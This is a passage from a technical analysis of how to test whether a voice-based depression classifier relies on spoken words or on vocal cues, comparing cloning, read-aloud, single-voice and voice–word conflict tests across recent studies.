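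Retraining shows what information survives in the clones, so it is the right design for choosing a cloning system or finding out how much the voice alone could predict. To judge a product, it is better to test the classifier unchanged, because that shows what the model can use. Polle and colleagues' 10.4-point drop shows how much performance a classifier of their type loses without the words of a mood answer, but not how heavily a classifier trained on real answers had relied on those words. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) similarly notes that a small classifier trained on a speech recogniser's internal features can succeed by using something the recogniser itself doesn't use.

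An unchanged classifier can do much worse on synthetic speech. In *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026), researchers altered recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease while keeping the words and most of the timing. In one version, they only encoded and rebuilt the speech, keeping the original voice. In the other, they replaced each short piece of sound with similar pieces from a healthy speaker. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for people saying set sentences in two Spanish datasets.

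| Speech tested | Colombian, unchanged detector | Colombian, retrained | Castilian, unchanged detector | Castilian, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | | 86 | |
| Encoded and rebuilt | 47 | 80 | 81 | 86 |
| Converted to a healthy voice | 54 | 76 | 70 | 82 |

On the Colombian recordings, rebuilding the speech was enough to reduce the unchanged detector's performance to chance. The retrained detector did as well as it had on the originals, so the signs of Parkinson's were still there. On the Castilian recordings, the same process only slightly reduced the unchanged detector's performance. Franzreb and colleagues suggest that the Colombian recordings may have differed too much from the speech used to train the software that rebuilds the sound. It would be hard to predict which of these datasets a new one will resemble.

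F1 depends on a threshold, so part of its sharp drop could come from a shift in everyone's scores. The F1 figures therefore probably overstate how much AUC would fall.

Something similar happens with emotion. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of acted emotions and had speech systems say the same words with the same emotions. On one dataset with four emotions, a classifier trained on human speech was 71% accurate on human recordings and 50% accurate on synthetic ones. A classifier trained on synthetic speech was 89% accurate on the synthetic recordings. Its task was easier because listeners had already removed the clips in which they couldn't hear the intended emotion. The words were the same in the human and synthetic recordings, so unfamiliar text can't explain the drop from 71% to 50%.

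Ge and colleagues then looked for the stage of synthesis that caused the loss in accuracy. They used CosyVoice 2, one of the systems in Polle and colleagues' study, which predicts a sequence of speech tokens from the text and then turns the tokens into sound. On another set of acted recordings, the unchanged classifier was 84% accurate both on the real speech and on speech that CosyVoice 2 rebuilt from the real recordings' tokens. When the system had to predict the tokens from the transcript, accuracy fell to 35%, even with the original recording as the reference. Discarding clips with no clear emotion raised it to only about 50%.

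In that case, the loss came almost entirely from the stage that determines how the words are spoken. Polle and colleagues' retrained classifier, by contrast, kept 89% of its above-chance AUC for emotion on CosyVoice 2's same-words clones. The datasets and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that a preservation score from retrained classifiers may not predict how well an unchanged classifier will perform.

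A tester can estimate the effect of unfamiliar synthetic speech by running both designs on the same-words clones. With DAM, this would mean freezing the encoders and retraining the final layers on clones of other speakers. Suppose the unchanged model reaches 0.70 and the retrained one 0.77. Both models have the words, so most of the 0.07 gap is probably due to unfamiliar sound. Some of it may arise because retraining also lets the model rely more on the words if cloning has weakened the cues in the voice.

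### What this means for Kintsugi's result

Kintsugi's preservation scores follow from its published AUCs:

- *Frankenstein*: (0.69 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5) = 0.66
- *1984*: (0.67 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5) = 0.59

The first figure equals Polle and colleagues' score for mood answers, but the match doesn't confirm the result, because one figure comes from an unchanged classifier and the other from retrained ones.

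As an illustration, suppose that cloning alone would have preserved as much of DAM's accuracy as it did in Polle and colleagues' same-words clones, between 0.89 and 0.95. DAM's AUC would then have been

0.5 + 0.89 × 0.29 = 0.76 to 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.78

before anyone changed the words. Cloning would account for 1.5 to 3 points of the 10-point drop on *Frankenstein*, leaving roughly 7 to 8.5 points for the change of text. On this reading DAM relies heavily on words.

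Now suppose instead that DAM reacts to clones as the unchanged Parkinson's detector reacted to converted voices in the Castilian recordings. Taking an F1 of 50 as chance, that detector kept (70 − 50) / (86 − 50), or 0.56, of its above-chance score. If DAM did the same, its AUC on same-words clones would be 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.29 = 0.66. That is slightly below its actual results on the two novels, so there would be no drop left for the words to explain. (After retraining, the same detector kept 0.89, the same as Polle and colleagues' figure for paragraph reading.)

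The second calculation borrows from a different disease, a different measure and a different kind of voice manipulation, so it only shows how much depends on the missing control. The first has other problems besides the retraining. Abramenko and colleagues used Sesame's system, which wasn't among the eight that Polle and colleagues tested. DAM scores 30-second segments, while Polle and colleagues used ten seconds at most, and a longer clone gives the system more time to drift from the speaker's usual delivery. Polle and colleagues also required a past diagnosis, which may select people with more obvious vocal signs.

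The topics also differ. Kintsugi's participants talked about holidays, sport and actors, which is closer to the weekend question than to the mood question. If fixing the words really made little difference to the weekend answers, a drop of 7 points or more on equally neutral topics is surprising. One possible reason is that DAM uses words better than a logistic regression on WavLM features does. This is plausible because Kintsugi trained one of DAM's encoders to imitate a text model. The other possible reason is that DAM handles the clones and the novels poorly.

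On the published evidence, the training history makes it likely that words contribute to DAM's score, but the cloning experiment can't say how much. Kintsugi's former team, or anyone else with suitable recordings, could find out by scoring several kinds of speech from the same people:

| Speech to score | What has changed since the row above |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | |
| Originals that the cloning system's codec has encoded and rebuilt | the sound is partly synthetic |
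| Clones repeating the reference recording | the system generates the delivery |
| Clones speaking the same person's words from another recording | the text no longer matches the reference |
| Clones all giving the same everyday answer | the words no longer differ between speakers |
| Clones all reading from a novel | the style is unfamiliar |

The drop in the model's performance from clones that speak their own words to clones that all give the same everyday answer is the best estimate of how much the model relies on words. A tester could also record real people reading the everyday answer aloud, which avoids synthetic speech.

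Some of these steps may lower the AUC by only 0.02 or 0.03, so measuring each one would take thousands of speakers. A tester with a few hundred should start with the clones that repeat the words of the reference recording. If DAM's AUC on those clones were 0.77, most of its drop would come from the change of text. If it were 0.69, nearly all of the drop would come from the cloning.

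## Checking the clones against people reading aloud

Long before voice cloning, researchers could keep the words the same by asking every participant to read one text aloud. Recent depression studies in Italy and China used Aesop's fable "The North Wind and the Sun". Researchers can also use such readings to check a cloning test, because they show how the classifier responds when the real person says the same words as the clone.

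### Comparing a reading with a clone

The tester records each person talking freely and then reading the passage. A cloning system copies the voice from the free speech and generates a reading of the same passage, and the unchanged classifier scores both the clone and the real reading. The speaker and the text are the same, so any difference between the two scores comes from the cloning or from ordinary variation between readings.

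The clone's reference recording shouldn't be the same real reading the clone is compared with, because the clone would then copy a delivery that already fits the text, as it does in the same-words control. The paragraph readings in Polle and colleagues' study have this limitation, so the loss of about 2 points after cloning is close to a best case.

The classifier can reach the same AUC on the clones as on the real readings while being right about different people, so the tester should also correlate the two sets of scores. This should be done separately for positive and negative speakers, because in a pooled group the scores would correlate simply because both are higher for positive speakers. A second real reading from each person provides a baseline. If scores from the two real readings correlate at 0.80, and scores from a real reading and a clone correlate at 0.75, the clone is nearly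 as good as another reading. If the correlation with the clone is 0.30, the clone's score mostly reflects something other than what determines the score on the real reading.

*Collection and Analysis of Repeated Speech Samples* describes a protocol that could be adapted for this check. Participants read two standard passages in each of three sessions. The researchers varied the task order to avoid biasing the results, and limited the number of tasks because long sessions might put people off. For the baseline, both readings should come from the same session, since a person's mood may have changed by the next one.

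In *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues used human listeners instead of a classifier to compare real voices with clones. Six of their 12 speakers had dysphonia, which makes a voice rough, strained or breathy. A commercial system cloned each speaker from about a minute of speech. Listeners spotted the clones of dysphonic voices more easily than those of healthy ones. In background noise, they also understood the dysphonic speakers' clones better than the speakers themselves, so the system had apparently removed some of the dysphonia.

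This is a concern for classifiers that rely on vocal roughness, which cloning should in principle preserve better than it preserves pauses. But dysphonia usually changes a voice far more than depression does, and it isn't clear whether cloning also removes slight roughness.

### Read and spontaneous speech from the same people

Recordings of people reading aloud are a good standard for judging clones, but reading aloud may change the signs of depression in speech. Several recent studies compared recordings of the same people reading and talking freely, with conflicting results about which works better for detecting depression.

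In *Depression Markers in Speech*, Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli (2026) used the Androids recordings of 64 Italian patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with depression and 54 controls. The participants read an Aesop fable and answered questions about everyday life. A neural network estimated six measurements of the lips and tongue from the sound, such as how far apart the lips were. The researchers then calculated how predictable, complex and repetitive the movement was in each measurement. A classifier using these 18 numbers was 73.2% accurate on the readings and 68.2% on the interviews. An earlier study's classifier, which used standard acoustic features, did better on the interviews (73.3%) than on the readings (69.6%). With fewer than 120 people, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so both differences between readings and interviews could be due to chance.

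The individual measures differ more clearly. Altalhi and colleagues report Cliff's δ, the share of patient–control pairs in which the patient has the higher value minus the share in which the control does. It converts directly to an AUC:

AUC = (1 + δ) / 2

The unpredictability of all six measurements together separated the groups better in the readings (δ = 0.50, equivalent to an AUC of 0.75) than in the interviews (δ = 0.23, equivalent to an AUC of 0.62). Altalhi and colleagues suggest that having to plan what to say makes everyone's articulation less predictable and hides some of the difference between the groups. The averages fit this explanation, since both groups were less predictable in the interviews and the change was larger for the controls. Repetitiveness separated the groups about equally well in both tasks, with AUCs of about 0.69 in the readings and 0.67 in the interviews.

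*Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that screening worked less well when people read aloud than when they talked about their own experiences. The study recorded 143 people aged 18 to 22 and counted a PHQ-9 total of 5 or more as positive, so the positive group had only mild to moderate symptoms. The AUC was 0.779 for reading an Aesop fable, 0.845 for describing either recent daily experiences or the saddest memory of the past two weeks, and 0.860 for describing the happiest memory.

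The words probably don't explain this gap, because the classifier used acoustic summaries of one-second pieces of speech, which contain a few words at most. Talking about a memory may instead bring out vocal differences that reading suppresses. The gap is also less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because it comes from five random splits of the same 143 people, with about 29 in each test group.

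*ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (Otani, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to Kintsugi's experiment that uses real speakers. The researchers trained classifiers on spontaneous voice messages from 86 Brazilians, then tested them without retraining on 74 other people, whose diagnoses came from a structured psychiatric interview. The new speakers described their past week and counted from 1 to 10. For the 38 women, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.925 on the descriptions and 0.836 on the counting. For the 36 men, the AUCs were 0.758 and 0.766.

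These classifiers labelled 50-millisecond frames, which are too short to contain a word, and then counted the frames labelled depressed. If the women's drop of 0.09 is real, it must have come mostly from a change in how they spoke. Participants had to count at one number per second, which removed their natural pace and probably much of their intonation. A classifier that can't recognise words can therefore still do worse on a fixed text. The samples are small, though, and the 95% interval for the women's counting runs from 0.684 to 0.952.

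Another recent study, *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026), can't settle the question because it never tests reading separately. It combined readings of the Aesop fable with interview answers from 23 Mandarin-speaking patients and 29 controls. The average F1 was 82.1% with answers on neutral topics, 84.4% with positive ones and 85.0% with negative ones. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of emotional topics over neutral ones, but these come from training the model 50 times on the same 52 people. Accuracy was 81.5% for neutral topics and 84.0% for negative ones, a difference of about one person.

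The table below adds the estimates from Polle and colleagues' study to these comparisons.

| Study and speakers | Source of label | Set text | Free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altalhi and colleagues, articulation measures, 118 people | psychiatrist's diagnosis | 73.2% accuracy | 68.2% accuracy |
| Same recordings, standard acoustic features | psychiatrist's diagnosis | 69.6% accuracy | 73.3% accuracy |
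| Zheng and colleagues, 143 people | PHQ-9 of 5 or more | AUC 0.779 | AUC 0.845 to 0.860 |
| Otani and colleagues, 38 women | psychiatric interview | AUC 0.836 (counting) | AUC 0.925 |
| Otani and colleagues, 36 men | psychiatric interview | AUC 0.766 (counting) | AUC 0.758 |
| Polle and colleagues, about 10,000 per activity | questionnaire and past diagnosis | AUC about 0.70 | AUC about 0.80 (mood), similar to reading (weekend) |

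Polle and colleagues' result deserves the most weight because their study is the largest. It suggests that talking freely adds little by itself, but that a question about mood adds a lot. However, their classifier used only ten seconds of speech and one type of encoder, and the smaller studies show that the result can depend on which features a classifier uses. Outside depression, reading sometimes works better. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Speech Analysis*, classifiers did consistently better on reading than on dialogue. The researchers think a set text removes irrelevant variation, but errors in separating the two speakers may also have made the dialogue harder to classify, as they note.

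A drop in AUC from free speech to reading is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a classifier uses the words. The drop will be too large if reading hides signs of depression and too small if reading makes them clearer. Testers can reduce this error by also having people read a transcript of something they said earlier, then comparing those readings with their readings of the set passage. Both are read speech, so much of the effect of reading cancels out.

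### What each method loses

People reading aloud differ in pace, pauses and vocal effort, but a cloning system has to generate much of the timing itself. In the Androids recordings, patients took 52.9 seconds on average to read the fable and controls took 47.4, a difference of 12%. A classifier could use this difference on the real readings, but the difference might disappear if every clone spoke at the system's usual rate.

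However, slow reading isn't always a sign of depression. Some of the patients may have read slowly because they were less practised readers. Among the people who read the fable and reported their education, 44% of the patients and 35% of the controls had eight years of schooling or less. Reading times differed much less among the young adults in Zheng and colleagues' study, averaging 43.2 seconds for those with symptoms and 42.2 for those without.

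Some people also can't or won't read aloud. All 54 Androids controls have a reading, but six of the 64 patients don't, although all 64 have an interview. Altalhi and colleagues don't explain the gap. If the most severely depressed patients skip the reading, the remaining patients will be harder to tell from the controls. Cloning avoids this problem because a clone of anyone who has spoken for long enough can read any passage.

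A set text also fixes how much people say. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a happy memory, people with symptoms spoke for 11 seconds on average and the others for 20. A classifier given the whole recording could use that difference, which disappears when people or clones read a fixed passage. The resulting drop in accuracy would look like reliance on words, although it has nothing to do with which words people chose.

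The main practical advantage of cloning is that it works on existing recordings, which matters because testers can't ask Kintsugi's thousands of participants to come back and read a page of *Frankenstein*. Adding another passage also takes just some computing time, whereas each extra passage lengthens the session for real readers.

### Two results near 0.70

The AUC estimated from Polle and colleagues' medians is about the same for clones made from mood answers as for real people reading. Clones made from the readings, which are also in the next table, lost about 2 points.

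| Speech | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|
| Real answers about mood | 0.81 |
| Clones of those speakers reading the set passage | 0.70 |
| Real paragraph readings | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Clones made from the readings, reading the set passage | 0.67 to 0.69 |

These are estimates from rounded medians. Readers can check the two values for real speech against the dashed lines in Polle and colleagues' plot of the clinical results.

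The match suggests that most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.70 came from removing the words. If cloning had badly damaged the voices, the classifier should have done clearly worse on the clones than on real readers.

But two errors could be cancelling out. Suppose people's voices reveal more when they talk about their mood than when they read, so that the voice alone would score 0.75 in a mood answer. Cloning could then have lowered the score by 0.05 and the clones would still match the readings. The last row of the table may be a sign of this. Both sets of clones read the same passage, yet the ones made from mood answers did slightly better, even though their references contained different words. The difference is only 0.01 to 0.03, which is too small to rely on when the figures are this approximate. It could also mean that the content of the mood answers affected the clones' delivery.

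The comparison also involves mostly different people. Polle and colleagues drew a random subset of about 10,000 speakers for each activity. If they drew the subsets independently, only about a third of the speakers in one would also be in the other. Two groups can also have equal AUCs whether or not an individual's clone and reading would get similar scores.

If each person had both scores, averaging them would show whether the clones and the readings carry different information about the speakers. If the two scores had the same errors, the average would still have an AUC of 0.70. If their errors were unrelated and the scores followed bell curves, the AUC would rise to 0.77.

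Polle and colleagues retrained their classifier for each type of speech, so the match can't show that an existing product such as DAM would give similar results for a clone and a real reading.

### When real readings are worth recording

Polle and colleagues advise checking on held-out data that cloning preserves the relevant signal before using it on a large scale. Recordings of people reading aloud are a stricter check, but they take time to collect. Whether they are worth the time depends mainly on how far the AUC falls when clones read the set passage.

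If the whole confidence interval for the drop in AUC is below 0.03, recordings of people reading aloud are probably unnecessary. Better clones might raise the AUC a little, but they probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the classifier hardly needs the words.

If the drop in AUC is about 0.10, as it was for DAM, the tester can repeat the test with real readers and no clones. On the same assumptions as before (40% positive speakers and a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUC estimates), a test with about 210 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.79 to 0.69. It would also be worth having them read their own earlier words, to account for the effect of reading aloud.

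For a drop between these sizes, a test with real readers soon becomes too expensive, since detecting a drop of 0.03 would take about 2,100 of them. A better plan is to clone the existing recordings and check the clones against about 100 real readings, half from positive speakers and half from negative ones. If the readings and clones correlate at 0.80 within one group of 50, the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.88, which is narrow enough to tell good clones from poor ones.

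The tester should also check whether cloning brings the two groups closer together, as it would if it made depressed voices sound healthier. This means subtracting each person's reading score from their clone's score and comparing the average change in the two groups. With 50 people per group and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between those averages, in standard deviations of the scores, is

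√(2 × (1 − 0.8)) × √(2 / 50) = 0.13

DAM's fall from 0.79 to 0.69 corresponds to the groups moving 0.44 standard deviations closer together. If cloning alone had caused a shift that large, 100 readers would almost certainly have been enough to detect it.

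## Reversing the test: one voice for all words, and words that contradict the voice

In the single-voice test, one synthetic voice speaks each participant's own words, so any accuracy that remains should come from the words. This reverses the test in which everyone reads a set passage, where the voices differ but the words are the same. The single-voice test is well suited to checking the model card's strict claim that DAM uses no lexical information. If the claim is true, DAM's AUC should be 0.5, and there is no need to work out how much of a drop came from poor cloning.

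### One neutral voice for everyone

The test has three steps:

1. Transcribe every recording.
2. Have the same synthetic voice speak all the transcripts in a neutral tone.
3. Run the unchanged classifier on the synthetic speech and compare its scores with the original speakers' labels.

The method comes from research on emotion. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2022) applied a brief version to eight models. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) then examined one of the best of these models in detail. It rates short podcast clips for valence (how positive the speaker sounds) and arousal (how excited or calm), among other things. Its encoder, wav2vec 2.0, was first trained on 63,000 hours of unlabelled speech. The test set had 12,902 clips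 from 60 speakers.

The researchers compared two versions of the model. In the frozen version, training on emotion ratings changed only a small output network. In the fine-tuned version, it also changed the upper layers of the encoder. The table shows how well each version's predictions agreed with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Version | Speech | Valence | Arousal |
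|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | original | 0.634 | 0.745 |
| Fine-tuned | one neutral voice | 0.386 | 0.041 |
| Frozen | original | 0.400 | 0.696 |
| Frozen | one neutral voice | 0.015 | 0.014 |

(The paper gives 0.592 for the frozen version's valence on the original clips, but it seems to have swapped the columns for valence and dominance, a third rating. The gains from fine-tuning that Wagner and colleagues report imply 0.400.)

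The fine-tuned model kept about three-fifths of its agreement with the valence ratings when the voice carried no useful information. The frozen version kept almost none, so the model had learned to use the words during fine-tuning. It did so without transcripts or instructions to use language, because the words helped predict the ratings.

Across the eight models, valence agreement on the original recordings correlated at 0.94 with valence agreement on the synthetic speech. A network trained only on the emotion data, without earlier training on speech, fell from 0.248 on the original recordings to zero on the synthetic speech. The two best models fell from 0.635 and 0.636 to 0.426 and 0.465. The models that seemed best at detecting how positive someone sounded were mostly the ones that relied most on the words.

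DAM's encoder was also fine-tuned, and it had already learned to transcribe speech, so a similar result would not be surprising. Freezing the encoder does not guarantee a different result. Polle and colleagues froze WavLM, but accuracy on the mood answers still fell sharply when everyone's words were the same.

### What can still differ between the clips

A synthetic voice takes some of its delivery from the text. It pauses at commas and may raise its pitch at the end of a question. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this, but their results suggest it made little difference. Agreement on arousal, which depends heavily on delivery, almost disappeared.

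That argument needs some care because of how the researchers measured agreement. They used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which penalises predictions for having the wrong average or spread as well as the wrong order:

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

Here r is the ordinary correlation between predictions and ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Suppose every synthetic clip sounds calm, so the arousal predictions vary only a tenth as much as the ratings. Even with a correlation of 0.3, the CCC could be no higher than 0.06. A CCC of 0.041 therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't rank the clips at all. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

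Newer synthesisers that fit their tone to the text could make the test less reliable, because the tester would mistake the effect of the tone for an effect of the words. A plain-sounding system is better here than an expressive one. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a voice that was not trained to express emotion, from the open-source speech toolkit ESPnet.

Transcript length can also reveal how fast someone spoke. If two people each talk for a minute, one might say 100 words and the other 150. At 150 words per minute, the synthetic clips would last 40 and 60 seconds, so the slower speaker could still be identified by clip length. DAM fills short final segments with silence, which would make the difference easier to detect. Cutting all the transcripts to the same number of words removes this cue.

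Transcription errors usually make the words look less important than they are. The speech recogniser that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used had a word error rate of 34.7%. For the same model, Wagner and colleagues had used human transcripts, which covered 55% of the test set, and found a valence agreement of 0.426 rather than 0.386. They also used a different synthetic voice, so the transcripts may not explain the whole difference. Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, found a larger effect on dialogue from the television series *Friends*. A text classifier scored about 52% with automatic transcripts and 61% with manual ones. (The measure was weighted F1, on which the best audio classifier scored 49%.)

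Speech recognition errors can also add information about the voice to the transcripts, for example if the recogniser makes more mistakes with people who mumble. Correcting a few hundred transcripts by hand would show whether this matters.

### A cheaper test of a stricter claim

The single-voice test uses a stock voice rather than clones, so there is no need to check whether cloning preserved signs of depression. The participants' voices never go into a synthesiser, and the stock voice can't be used to impersonate a patient.

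It also needs fewer people, because it compares one uncertain AUC with a known value, 0.5, whereas measuring a small drop in AUC means comparing two uncertain figures. If 40% of speakers are positive, about 270 people give an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.60, and about 1,100 give the same chance of detecting 0.55. Detecting a drop of 0.03 in a fixed-passage test takes roughly 850 to 3,000 people.

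An AUC close to 0.5 is harder to interpret than a high one. The classifier may ignore words, or it may fail on synthetic speech, as the Parkinson's detector did on rebuilt recordings. Running it on same-words clones helps distinguish these explanations. If DAM scored 0.76 on the clones and 0.51 on the single voice, it could evidently handle synthetic speech but got little from the words. Repeating the test with two or three stock voices also helps, in case one voice pushes every score to an extreme where the words have no further effect.

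No published study seems to have run this test on an unchanged depression classifier. Cui and colleagues came closest when they resynthesised speech from transcripts, but they trained a new classifier on the result. Anyone could run the test on DAM, because the model is public and DAIC-WOZ has transcripts and PHQ-8 labels. With 189 interviews, however, the test would reliably detect only an AUC of about 0.63 or more.

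### Changing one word at a time

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tested which words affected the score. They used CheckList, a toolkit for testing language models, to fill sentence templates with negative, neutral or positive words. The templates came from airline reviews and produced sentences such as "That was an excellent flight". The same neutral voice spoke every sentence. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average valence predictions on a scale from 0 to 1.

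| Text | Negative word | Neutral word | Positive word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.588 |
| Word in a sentence | 0.395 | 0.565 | 0.692 |
| Sentence with a negation | 0.372 | 0.450 | 0.509 |

The model responded to the sentiment of the words, and more strongly when they were in a sentence. Adding "really" or "somewhat" had little effect. Negating a negative word, as in saying that a flight wasn't dreadful, should make the sentence more positive, but the average score fell slightly, from 0.395 to 0.372, which could be due to chance. The average for neutral words fell significantly when they were negated, from 0.565 to 0.450, although this shouldn't make a sentence much more negative.

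The model seems to have learned a shortcut, treating "not" as a sign of low valence without learning how it changes the meaning of a sentence. In the training data, clips with more negations tended to have lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.142). Two other results support this explanation. Fine-tuning made the number of negations much easier to recover from the encoder's internal features, and on real clips the model tended to rate speakers too negatively when they used more negations.

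A depression classifier could learn similar patterns, and an AUC would not show which ones. For DAM, a tester could write a 30-second account of a weekend and change one detail at a time, such as whether the speaker went out with friends or stayed at home. Each version should be read several times in the same voice to average out random variation. Kintsugi's thresholds for "no depression" and "severe" are only 0.38 apart, so if a few words could change the score by that much, they could move someone from the top of the "no depression" range into "severe".

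### When the voice and the words disagree

A conflict test uses speech in which the words point to one answer and the voice to another. The classifier's answer shows which of the two it gives more weight.

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) uses voice cloning to build such a test. A language model wrote 104 sentences that were happy, sad, angry or neutral. Three cloning systems each produced four versions of every sentence, copying the delivery from a happy, sad, angry or neutral recording. The emotion of the words differed from that of the voice in three-quarters of the resulting 1,248 clips.

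The researchers played the clips to four spoken language models, which are chatbots that accept audio, and instructed them to judge the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words. When a sentence named its emotion, the models chose that emotion for 80% to 100% of the clips, depending on the model and the cloning system. They chose the voice's emotion for 25% to 29%, about what a model would get by following the words every time, since the words and the voice agree in a quarter of clips. Over the whole set, Cramér's V was 0.65 between the models' answers and the emotion of the words, and 0.08 between their answers and the emotion of the voice.

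By contrast, an ordinary emotion classifier, trained on recordings of acted emotions, matched the voice in 46% to 53% of clips and the words in no more than 33%. The cloned voices therefore carried emotion that a model could detect, but less than real speech does. Human listeners identified the intended emotion in 71% of real recordings, but in only 62%, 58% and 39% of the clips from the three cloning systems. This biases the test towards the words, because cloning preserves them better than the delivery.

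In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead used existing recordings of real people. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. The next table shows the results for the five models that accept audio; a sixth took only text. Where the recordings contained words, the table includes runs with audio alone and runs with audio plus a transcript.

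| Condition | Questions | Accuracy with audio | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 3,428 | 15% to 42% | 17% |
| Words and voice agree | 3,155 | 31% to 43% | 27% |
| Words and voice conflict | 381 | 36% to 43% | 39% |
| No words, only sounds such as laughter or sighs | 975 | 16% to 23% | 33% |

When the words and voice conflicted, the models did about as well as a program that always gave the most common answer. With so few questions, the standard error is at least 2.5 percentage points, so even the best model's score of 42.6% isn't clearly better than that program's 39%. The conflicting clips were all sarcastic lines from television, while the other conditions used different recordings, and sarcasm may be hard to label for reasons besides the conflict.

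The condition with neutral words resembles a fixed-passage test with real speakers, because actors say the same plain sentences in different emotions. Most of the models did better than chance, so they were using some information from the voice. But adding the transcript often made them less accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral text led it to classify the speaker's emotion as neutral.

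### Hearing a cue and acting on it

A model may detect something in the voice and still leave it out of its decision. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested this with four commercial systems that hold spoken conversations: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. The systems played an emergency dispatcher, a bank's fraud officer and a charity recruiter. One synthetic caller cried while insisting that everything was fine, another authorised an $8,400 transfer in a frightened voice, and a third agreed sarcastically to volunteer. Callers in the control calls used the same opening words but sounded calm or sincere.

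When the voice and the words disagreed, the systems followed the words in 59 of 60 calls. The overall figure, 119 of 120, is less informative because half of the calls were controls with no conflict. All four systems ended every call with the crying caller as if nothing were wrong.

Yet three of the four models could detect the speaker's tone when asked about it directly. Bartelds and colleagues played them the opening clips and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. These three models answered yes far more often for the emotional version than for the calm or sincere one, and one of them, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, made no mistakes. Five human listeners also recognised the intended emotion every time.

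Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped in the bank scenario, where they stopped the frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 calls, but it made almost no difference with the crying caller. The exact rates mean little, because the study used only three scenarios, and five calls with the same opening clip are closer to repeated measurements than to independent cases. But the gap between what the systems could detect and what they acted on is too wide to dismiss, which is one more reason to test a depression classifier without changing it first.

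### Would a depression classifier behave the same way?

These conflict tests covered emotion recognition and general audio models, but no clinical classifiers. Most of the models answer questions in words and were developed from text-only language models, which may have biased them toward text. DAM has no language model to write answers. Its purpose is closer to that of the emotion classifier that relied mostly on the voice, although one of its encoders was trained to imitate BERT.

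Jing and Laban (2026) give another reason for caution in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. They measured how far the words and voice disagreed in three existing sets of recordings, without creating any conflicts. Each standard deviation of disagreement raised the odds that OpenAI's audio model would misjudge the emotion by 15% to 25%. Simple classifiers trained on six numbers, three describing the words and three the voice, did better when the two disagreed, because the disagreement was itself a clue.

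The voice measurements came from a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model, the same kind of model that inferred valence partly from the words in the single-voice test. Jing and Laban may therefore have missed some of the disagreement between voice and words. But their result shows that two types of model can respond to the same conflict in opposite ways. A depression classifier might even learn to treat cheerful words in a flat voice as a sign of depression.

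A tester could find out whether the voice or the words influence the classifier more by swapping words between speakers. For example, the tester could pair someone who scored 19 on the PHQ-9 with someone who scored 2, and have each person's clone speak the other's transcript. Every clip then has a positive voice with negative words or the reverse, so the AUC with clips labeled by voice and the AUC with clips labeled by words must add up to 1. If labeling by voice gives an AUC of 0.42, labeling by words gives 0.58, and the words have the stronger influence. An AUC of 0.5 could mean that the influences are equal or that the classifier can't use either, so the tester also needs clones that speak their own words.

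Like the test with cloned emotions, this test is biased towards the words. It also puts one patient's words in another patient's voice, which calls for specific consent and harmless topics.

### Combining the tests

The fixed-passage and single-voice tests fit into a two-by-two design, which varies the voice and the words separately.

| | Speaker's own words | Fixed words |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the speaker's own voice | same-words control: voice and words both differ | fixed-passage test: only the voice differs |
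| One standard voice | single-voice test: only the words differ | same clip for everyone: AUC of 0.5 |

Polle and colleagues ran the tests in the top row for depression and anxiety, retraining their classifier each time. On the mood answers, the estimated AUCs were about 0.79 with the speakers' own words and 0.70 with the set passage. Kintsugi's experiment covers only the top right cell.

All four cells contain synthetic speech, so its unfamiliar sound should distort comparisons between them less than comparisons with the original recordings. The tester can make the cells even more comparable by creating the standard voice with the same cloning system, using a calm recording of a volunteer. If that system reads emotional text expressively, the tester should repeat the bottom row with a plainer synthesiser.

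### Why the shares don't add up

DAM's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69 when the clones read *Frankenstein*. This drop of 0.10 is about a third of the original AUC's 0.29 margin above chance, but it does not necessarily mean that the words supply a third of the classifier's accuracy and the voice the rest.

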